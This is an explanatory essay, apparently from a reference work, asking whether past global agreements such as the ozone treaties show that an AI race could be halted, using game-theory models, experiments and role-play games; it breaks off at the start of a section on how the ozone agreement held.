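# Past global agreements as evidence that an AI race can be halted

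## The claim that competition cannot be halted

Coordination fatalism is the view that rivals in a high-stakes competition cannot make and keep an agreement to stop, so planning for a halt is pointless. In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), it usually concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Proponents argue that a company or government that holds back only gives up its place to a less cautious rival. Critics reply that states have stopped or limited dangerous competition before. They cite the treaties that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, the limits on nuclear weapons, the ban on biological weapons and the moratorium on commercial whaling. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) includes space weapons and the bioengineering of humans in a similar list and calls superhuman AI "far from inevitable".

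Writers who say that AI competition cannot be halted mean quite different things, and whether past agreements rebut them depends on which claim they are making.

A race is a competition in which each actor speeds up or takes more risk because it fears that others will get ahead. Two firms that would each spend just as much if the other didn't exist are competing but not racing. A halt stops an activity, a slowdown reduces its pace, and a limit keeps it below some ceiling or restricts it to fewer actors. People often cite limits as halts, which makes the historical record look stronger than it is. Restraint is an actor's decision, alone or by agreement, not to develop or use something it could have pursued. Defection is breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it, and verification is how the parties check on one another.

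### The argument at its strongest

Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He takes the name Moloch from an Allen Ginsberg poem and uses it for situations that all the participants hate but none can end, which he calls multipolar traps. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

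The trap is that each farmer gains by switching off his filter, whatever the others do. If k farms have no running filter, a farm with one earns 700 − k dollars and a farm without one earns 1,000 − k. A farmer who switches off saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he gains $299, while the other 999 farms lose $999 between them. In the story, the farmers then sign a voluntary pact. One man stays out and earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and they begin to leave.

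Nobody in this story inspects the filters or fines anyone. A fine of more than $299 a month, on signatories and outsiders alike, would keep every filter running, and Alexander tells the story as an objection to libertarianism. The fatalist then points out that states, unlike fish farmers, have no government above them. Alexander extends the pattern to arms races, writing that large countries spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their budgets on defence, which only drains money if there is no war.

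Unlike the farmers' defection, competitive selection works even if nobody chooses it: actors that compete harder survive and spread, and those that hold back lose ground. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies this idea to AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, characteristics pass to later generations, and some variants spread faster than others. It argues that AI systems meet all three, because developers build many designs, firms with weaker designs copy stronger ones, and buyers under pressure take whatever works best, including systems with weaker ethical constraints. Selection depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years, and software generations can be very short.

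On this argument, a developer who builds a safe system does not solve the problem, because others will build less restrained systems that displace it. Hendrycks illustrates this with a scenario, which he labels speculative, in which "companies and countries that resist or barter with these trends will simply be outcompeted". But his paper is mainly about which AI systems spread, not which states survive, and the argument is weaker when applied to states. Firms do go bankrupt, but states that forgo a weapon rarely disappear, and they can reverse that decision. Selection also depends on differences between competitors. If all of them stop, none gains an advantage, and if those who continue face heavy penalties, stopping may be the fitter course. Hendrycks proposes regulation and other institutions as counterweights, so his paper supports only the conditional claim that the least restrained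 will prevail if there is no coordination.

The trap and the selection argument together make the strongest case for fatalism. The technology promises a large and early advantage. No party can be sure that the others have stopped, and being the only one to stop is worse than racing. A single defection in any year may also undo an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that five parties each have a 99 per cent chance of complying each year, independently of one another. The chance that all five comply for twenty years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the agreement fails, the party that kept it longest will be furthest behind. The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the parties act independently. Parties to real agreements watch each other, reward compliance and respond to cheating, and one defection does not always end an agreement.

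### Three conclusions that fatalists draw

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, come closest to claiming that a halt is impossible. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they write that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, had earlier proposed a more careful thesis, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom says this could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people try, or people might never develop something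 they could have, even though other research continues. A permanent ban on some kind of AI would be an example of the second case, so using the conjecture to prove such a ban impossible would be circular. The conjecture also sets no date, and Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, treats the conjecture as a warning. Because some possible technologies could end civilization, he sees good reason for coordinated efforts to make it false.

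Many people think a halt is possible but too unlikely to plan for. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, similarly says in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that military incentives make a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic. He is more hopeful about lesser measures and proposes safeguards that he calls "circuit breakers".

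Low odds alone do not make planning for a halt pointless. Planning is worthwhile whenever the probability that it brings about a halt, multiplied by the value of that halt, exceeds the value of the resources it uses. For anyone who thinks human survival is at stake, the value of a halt is enormous. Someone who rejects planning because the odds are low therefore has to show that the probability is minute, or that the attempt does damage of its own, for instance by slowing only those who comply. Expecting failure also makes a halt less likely, because if every party expects the others to continue, none prepares the inspections and draft texts that a halt would need.

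Other fatalists concede that agreements sometimes work but deny that they last. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "only delay the inevitable". They argue that competition favors whoever does not stop, and that those competitors eventually set the terms. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, points out that plenty of water sits in lakes and glaciers far above the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. It also compares how Britain's colonies became independent. Independence was probably coming in any case, but Canada and Australia reached it slowly and calmly, while in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

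Sandberg also argues that the order in which technologies arrive is not fixed and can matter. Vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and if they had, the New World would have escaped massive epidemics. So even if fatalists are right that a technology will eventually arrive, delaying it may still be worthwhile, depending on what people do with the time.

### Substitutes and overwhelming advantages

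Barnett and colleagues support their determinism with two kinds of evidence. The first is that inventors often reach the same result independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 when each discovered the process now used to smelt the world's aluminium. The second is that societies without contact, such as Spain and the Aztec state, both developed irrigation, currency and tax bureaucracies. Kelly (2010) had already argued from simultaneous inventions that if history were replayed, inventions would appear in a very similar sequence. Such cases show that one inventor's abstention makes little difference while others are free to continue. But neither Hall nor Héroult worked under a ban, so their simultaneous discovery is not evidence about what happens when all parties agree to stop.

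Barnett and colleagues also address apparent counterexamples. They argue that nuclear power was easy to nearly end in the United States because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply. They think the true test is a technology with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities", such as nuclear weapons, which many countries developed and stockpiled despite international efforts (though most countries never did). They accept human cloning as an apparent "genuine counterexample", but discount it because cloning would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage and became feasible only about one generation ago. They therefore limit their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Efforts to prevent the development of these technologies will fail, they argue, although delay or regulation may be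 possible.

They cite three further failures: Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. In each case an authority tried to withhold or censor something that people outside its control could still pursue. None was an agreement among rivals to stop together, so these episodes are better evidence about export controls and censorship than about treaties.

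Writers disagree about whether AI meets the condition. Barnett and colleagues think it clearly does, because machines could in principle perform any task and a country that abstained would quickly fall far behind. Aguirre argues that artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable, would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it", so the winner of the race would gain nothing it could keep. If rivals came to believe him, they would have less incentive to race, even if the technology stayed the same.

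### Is the claim unfalsifiable?

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes the Mechanize essay at length and answers it section by section. Both sides have a commercial interest. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on AI that represents individual users and keeps them economically competitive, and the Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs.

Drago observes that the claim narrows as the essay goes on. At first technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the preconditions exist, but later only those with a decisive advantage are inevitable. He calls this way of arguing unfalsifiable for two reasons. First, it sets no time limit. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. If a determinist can reply that wheeled traffic reached Mexico eventually, no delay, however long, could be evidence against determinism. Second, whenever people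 could have developed a technology and did not, the determinist can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage, so a technology's importance is judged by whether it was developed.

The claim that agreements only delay a technology cannot be tested unless someone names a date, because any halt that still stands may yet end. The conditional claim, that states will not give up a technology with a large enough advantage, can be tested if people judge the advantage beforehand. Barnett and colleagues list signs they could use: whether cheap substitutes exist, how far the technology outperforms them, and how soon it brings benefits. Someone who scored technologies on these signs before learning their fate might find one that scored high but that states gave up anyway, which would show the claim to be false. The treatment of cloning is more troubling. Whether a technology is slow to bring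 benefits can be checked, but Barnett and colleagues raise this only to explain away a case that went against their claim. They also say that one generation is too short a trial, without saying how long a trial would be enough.

Drago's examples support his argument less than he hopes. Subsidies helped make renewable energy competitive with fossil fuels, and the American government put people on the Moon well before any market would have. These cases show that people can change the order in which technologies arrive and how quickly they do, which is a fair answer to the claim that they arrive in "roughly the same order". But they don't show rivals giving up something that promised them an overwhelming advantage, and the Moon landing came out of a race.

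### What a counterexample has to show

One clear case of rivals stopping refutes the claim that rivals never stop, even if the case has little in common with AI. The claim that rivals never stop when the advantage is quick and overwhelming is harder to refute, because only a halt in a race for such an advantage would contradict it. A halt where no such advantage was at stake, such as an agreement on a product with a cheap replacement, is compatible with the claim. Races that continued despite attempts to stop them support it but cannot prove that it will hold in the next case.

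Much then depends on how strictly D is defined. In the strict sense, a decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder no longer needs to fear retaliation. Nuclear weapons stopped offering that once a second hostile state had them, and few technologies have ever offered it. A fatalist who insists on the strict sense will therefore find hardly any cases for or against the claim. A looser and more plausible view is that halts become rarer as the advantage grows. On this view, technologies that offered less than a decisive advantage still count as evidence, and they count for more the closer they came to offering one. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas makes a similar point about the history of invention. He grants that recent societies more like our own can teach us more, but he objects to excluding surprising cases because they happened somewhere premodern or obscure. Even so, a successful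 halt shows only that halts are possible and tells us little about how often to expect them.

Any agreement that someone offers as a precedent for AI therefore faces four questions.

1. Was there a real race? If the parties had little to gain by going on, their stopping proves little. What they believed at the time matters most, since fear of falling behind drives a race whether or not the fear is correct. People disagree on this even about AI. Where Ferguson sees two races, Scharre tells Rodriguez that the military side of the American rivalry with China is an "adoption competition", and that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget.

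2. Did the agreement cause the stop? Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened under it and what would have happened without it. States tend to join treaties that they already mean to keep. Treaty selection bias is the error of crediting the treaty with behaviour that its members would have shown anyway.

3. How complete was the stop, and how long did it last? A party may comply in public and defect in secret. It may also attempt a breakout, a quick move from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond. Sandberg, after reviewing bans on things as different as margarine and blinding lasers, finds that none has been "watertight". A leaky ban can still do most of its work where harm builds up gradually, and it can be useless where a single violation would be fatal.

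4. Which conditions made it possible, and does AI share them? Bans can work, on Sandberg's reading, when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, or when the incentives to get it are strong. Dual-use technologies, which serve permitted and forbidden purposes alike, add the difficulty that breaches are hard to recognise. Aguirre would build an AI agreement on compute, the amount of computation that developers use to train or run a system, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. By Sandberg's criteria that makes AI a mixed case: the machinery is costly and conspicuous, and a great many people want what it produces.

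## Models and experiments on when rivals stop racing

Researchers can use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to express the fatalist's trap in numbers. They can then work out what keeps rivals in the trap and what would let them out.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals each choose whether to stop or race. A player gets T (the temptation) for racing while the other stops, R (the reward) if both stop, P (the punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) for stopping alone. Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

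| A player's payoff | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 5 | 1 |

Racing gives the higher payoff in both columns, so both players race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. A promise to stop doesn't help, because a player still gains by breaking it. Alexander's fish farmers face the same problem with a thousand players. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) finds at least aspects of this game in many international problems, including tuna fishing, the ozone layer and climate change, but only "in their primitive forms"; a treaty can change the payoffs.

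Rivals who meet repeatedly can also make future cooperation depend on present conduct. Suppose both stop racing, and each holds back until it sees the other break the agreement. If one side cheats, the other notices after k rounds and then races for good. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. Players who are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round have a low δ.

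A player who keeps the agreement gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks it gets T for k rounds and P in every later round, which is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The parties have to care more about the future when detection is slower, so δ must be at least 0.50 if the other side notices a breach after one round, 0.71 if it takes two rounds, and 0.84 if it takes four.

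So an agreement can hold even with no government above the parties. But the same calculation doesn't show that they will reach one, because permanent racing is also stable. A player who expects the other to race in every round does best by racing too.

### When one breach ends the game

The repeated game assumes that the injured side can still hit back. The fatalist's best formal point is that with AI it might not be able to. Let q be the probability that a breach brings a decisive advantage before anyone notices it, and let the winner then collect W in every later round. If the breach fails to do this, both sides go back to racing and get P. The condition for keeping the agreement becomes

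δ^k ≥ (T − R)/[T − P − q(W − P)].

If victory is worth 5 per round, the same as the temptation payoff, a q of 25 per cent and a lag of one round raise the minimum δ from 0.50 to 0.67. If q is 50 per cent, no δ below 1 is enough. If victory is worth 21 per round, no δ below 1 is enough even when q is only 10 per cent. More patience can't sustain the agreement in these last two cases, because it raises the value of a lasting victory as well as that of a lasting peace.

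The argument depends on how large a lead AI would give, which is an empirical question, and on the chance, q, of getting that lead in secret. If a forbidden project needs three years and the others discover it within three months, q is small. Faster detection therefore helps both by cutting short the cheat's gains and by leaving the project less time to succeed.

### Inspections that reveal too much

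Rivals seldom agree to good monitoring, despite its apparent benefits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors see more than the weapons they are looking for.

In one model, one state could arm and a second, which monitors it, wants to prevent that. The second state can attack or build up its own arms, both of which are costly, or it can offer a settlement. Under an arms control deal, the first state gives up arming and is rewarded with a more generous settlement, funded by what both sides save by not arming or fighting. The first state complies if the reward, multiplied by the chance of losing it after cheating, is at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming.

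A state that could arm does not have to admit inspectors if satellites, spies and intercepted messages are likely enough to reveal cheating on a deal. Coe and Vaynman expect this to be easier for warships than for equally powerful cyber weapons, since warships are large and look unlike civilian goods. Monitoring must be better the faster cheating could succeed and the more it would shift power. It can be less strict when the deal allows some weapons. Holding a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less scrutiny than holding it to none, because a few extra weapons shift power less when the state already has a hundred.

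When outside intelligence can't show whether a state is complying, that state has to give the other side access. Monitoring must then reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or arm than keep the deal (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France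 insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side's spies could count.

Coe and Vaynman study arms races in three settings, the third of which is the Cold War. These races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off explains a substantial part of all failures to control arms. But they chose the settings themselves, and finding the trade-off somewhere in each doesn't show how many negotiations failed because of it.

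Their model also provides an argument against the fatalist. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, even if a cheat could quickly gain a decisive capability and the other side could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach at once, and both would then be in the same position as if they had never made a deal. Until then, the deal would have saved them the cost of racing. In the terms used above, q would be zero. The monitoring wouldn't need to be perfect, because the cheat would also give up the reward for compliance.

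However, a state that expects to win an open race would demand a large reward. The model also assumes that the two sides can divide whatever they dispute in any proportion, which may not be true of real disputes. For AI, much depends on which secrets inspectors would find near the machines. Dual-use technology makes this exposure worse because it calls for closer inspection. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states hesitate to limit a technology that has valuable civilian uses.

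### Agreements that enforce themselves

Even quick detection of a breach deters nobody unless the injured party responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the American government typically avoids responding because it is so keen to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This is a critic's reading of one government's conduct, but cooperation in the repeated game also depends on the injured side responding. If that side responds to a breach with probability g and otherwise tolerates it, the right-hand side of the first condition rises from 0.5 to 0.5/g. If it responds no more than half the time, no amount of patience makes the agreement hold.

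Such leniency can be rational, because a punisher who races forever gets only 1 per round, while one who forgives would get 3 again. A cheat who foresees this has no reason to fear the threat of endless racing. Game theorists therefore look for "renegotiation-proof" agreements, in which the parties would not prefer to cancel the punishment when it came due.

No third party can enforce a treaty between states, so the treaty itself must make it worthwhile to join and comply. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study environmental treaties under this constraint. The first jointly determines how many countries sign, what the terms are and what non-signatories do. The second is a repeated game with a renegotiation-proof agreement. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty improves little on what they would do without one.

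The figures from Alexander's lake illustrate why membership stays low. Since each $300 filter saves every farm $1 a month, a pact benefits its members only if more than 300 farms join. A pact of 301 farms is stable, because if one left, the other 300 would gain nothing by carrying on, the pact would collapse and the leaver would be worse off. Each member earns only $1 a month, while each farm outside earns $301. A 302nd member would earn only $2, so no other farm joins. Together, the farms then earn about 30 per cent of what they would earn with every filter running.

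Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, emphasises that a treaty must therefore enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions against outsiders could do both, but he warns that severe ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. His pessimism about agreements among large numbers of parties applies less to frontier AI while only a few companies and states can build it. If the cost of building it falls, more parties will have to join the agreement.

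### When racing endangers everyone

The games so far have left out the danger that a race could end in disaster for the winner too. Suppose that racing brings a catastrophe on both sides with probability c, and that a catastrophe is worth 0 to each, the same as being left behind. The temptation payoff then falls from 5 to 5(1 − c), and it drops below 3 once c exceeds 40 per cent. At 50 per cent the payoffs are:

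| A player's payoff | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Now each side prefers to stop if the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, although each could catch a hare alone. Stopping no longer requires a threat of future punishment, but it does require trust, because a player who expects the other to race should still race. With these payoffs, a player should stop only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to stop. If c is 80 per cent, a 9 per cent chance is enough. Verification still matters, but mainly to reassure parties who want to stop.

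Forty per cent is a high threshold because the example treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe is worth −20, the temptation payoff drops below the reward at a risk of only 8 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on how bad the parties think a rival's victory would be and on what each believes about the danger. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent still faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race, and a far more worried rival may then decide that it has to race too.

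Shared danger also weakens the argument from competitive selection. Santos and Pacheco (2011) modelled a population in which cooperators and defectors spread or decline according to how well they do. Without a risk of collective failure, cooperators die out, however many there are at the start. With such a risk, cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators is above a critical level, until it reaches a stable mixture with defection. The greater the risk, the more cooperators that mixture contains. Below the critical level, cooperators still die out. Selection therefore does not always favour the least restrained, but a few restrained actors on their own may achieve nothing.

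### How many teams, and what they know

In the stag hunt the danger is fixed, but AI developers can partly control it by taking more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams go faster by taking less care. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

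When no team knows any capability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each win is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls as µ grows, because cutting safety then gives less of an advantage over more capable rivals.

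More information about capabilities usually makes disaster more likely. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. The danger is therefore greatest when the race is close. The model's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when µ = 2.

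| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Extra teams can therefore lower the risk if capability matters a lot. For instance, at µ = 4 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. When µ and enmity are both low, public information can also be safer than private information.

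The teams in this model cannot decide to stop, so it measures how dangerous a race is and has no bearing on whether rivals would agree to end one. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims, which might move the teams away from the equilibrium. Their warning about information concerns capabilities, whereas inspectors check compliance. An inspection may well reveal both, however, and if the agreement later fails, each side will resume the race knowing how close the other is. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes trust and agreement harder to build.

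### Experiments with a shared threshold

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people stop when they share a danger. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into thirty groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Each group had to collect €120, or €20 per student. If it fell short, its members had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the group, of losing all the money they had kept.

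When the risk of losing their money was 90 per cent, five of the ten groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At 50 per cent, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 per cent none did. The students' incentives explain much of this. A student who paid a fair share and saw the group succeed kept €20. One who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. So failing at 10 per cent made financial sense. The five failures at 90 per cent are more troubling, since those students would all have been better off reaching the target.

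Communication may help with that. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players announce a target for the group and a pledge of their own before they paid, though neither was binding. Their 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in forty groups of ten, played once for money after five practice rounds. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, each member lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Three other versions made the loss uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both. A spinning wheel settled the unknown values after the players had paid.

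| | Average group contribution (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. With a known threshold, 98 per cent of players gave at least as much as they had pledged, and the two failures each happened because one player gave far less. With an unknown threshold, 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged, and when the loss was uncertain too, 75 per cent did. The average pledge was slightly higher when the threshold was unknown than when it was known.

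The payoffs explain these results. With a known threshold, a fair share of 15 chips costs €6. If the other nine players have given their shares, a player who gives nothing saves €6 but loses more than €15, so the game is a kind of ten-player stag hunt. With an unknown threshold, each additional chip between 100 and 200 cuts the risk of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the chip's buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05. A €1 chip therefore returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the whole group, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

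Cooperation can survive some uncertainty. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it. Their players behaved much as predicted. A later review, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, adds that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

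This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability a system would become catastrophic, or whether there is a sharp boundary. Governments could still agree on a limit that everyone knows, such as an amount of compute. But crossing a negotiated limit does not in itself cause a disaster, so the treaty would have to impose the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend designing treaties this way and cite the trade restrictions that protected the ozone agreement.

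### Role-played AI races

The closest thing to an experiment on AI itself is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some of them in secret. The last stage of research leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three of the designers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The three pooled their impressions with a fourth researcher, who led the discussion.

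When all research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader. In only a few games did the parties agree to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then told each party privately how easy cheating would be, given the effort that had gone into verification, and asked whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources defected. In almost every game, the facilitators also explicitly offered the winning team the option to delay deployment over safety concerns, and no team took it.

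Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not conclude that the race is unstoppable, and they write that AI has no predetermined path. In their experience, the best prospects came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and signing treaties with rigorous verification. But they give few counts from the 43 games and had written records for only 17. The game's designers also ran it, judged the outcome of the players' moves and interpreted the results, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

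The rules may also explain part of the pattern. Teams had formal victory conditions, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the final turn. A player who breaks an agreement on the last turn can't be punished in later rounds, so the threat of retaliation no longer gives a reason to comply. Real governments rarely know which turn is the last, although a state that expected a decisive breakthrough might act as if it did.

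### From players to states

Some differences between laboratory groups and states make cooperation harder for states, and others make it easier. The students in Magdeburg had equal resources, understood the rules and could not dispute the odds, since they watched the wheel spin. Governments are unequal and disagree about the danger, which should make cooperation harder for them. But the students were anonymous and played for money only once. They couldn't inspect each other, reward compliance, exclude a free rider from trade or punish anyone afterwards. States can do all of this, so a group's failure in the laboratory does not imply that a treaty would fail.

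States also decide through representatives. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) describes a collective-risk game in which representatives played for their groups and could be voted out. People chose representatives who pressed the other side into cooperating. This is closer to politics than a game in which individuals play for themselves, but a state also contains armed forces, companies and ministries with their own interests, and a later government may inherit an agreement it dislikes.

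The experiments are most useful for comparisons. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the different versions at random, so the difference between 18 successes in 20 games with a known threshold and none in 20 with an uncertain one is good evidence that the uncertainty caused cooperation to collapse. The 90 per cent success rate is not an estimate of how likely governments would be to cooperate once scientists had found a threshold.

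Role-play lacks even that comparison, because no matching set of games was run with one rule changed. At least 39 of the 43 games included some people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their background made their moves better informed, but they weren't heads of government and didn't have to face voters, generals or a real catastrophe. Curiosity about how the story ends can give a team a reason to deploy that no president would have, and a team can cheat on a treaty to make the game more interesting without losing anything.

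## The ozone treaties

People who argue that an AI race is not inevitable often begin with the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances under these treaties, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves them. That is nearly a halt, but it is less clear that countries had been racing beforehand.

### From a 1974 paper to a worldwide phase-out

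Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers first used in refrigerators, because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. They later put them in air conditioners and, above all, in aerosol spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

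Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and reacts with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier, and one 1971 estimate was that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Cass Sunstein (2007) describes how differently the United States and Europe reacted. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants except for essential uses. The European public cared less, and industry warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs, so most European governments settled for voluntary codes. Europe then overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. In 1982, members of the American delegation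 to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known what they knew by then.

Two events in 1985 revived the negotiations. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation that required no cuts, and a scientific paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. The protocol that followed two years later set only partial limits, which its parties then tightened.

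| Year | Agreement | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Governments agree to cooperate on research and to negotiate further |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Richer countries agree to freeze their use of the main CFCs and halve it by the end of the 1990s; poorer countries get ten more years |
| 1990 | London revisions | Richer countries agree to end CFC use by 2000 and to pay into a fund for poorer ones |
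| 1992 | Copenhagen revisions | Richer countries bring their deadline forward to 1996 |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Parties agree to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) steeply by the late 2040s |

HFCs are among the chemicals that replaced CFCs. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so the Kigali Amendment is a climate agreement that uses the ozone treaty's institutions.

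### How the agreement held

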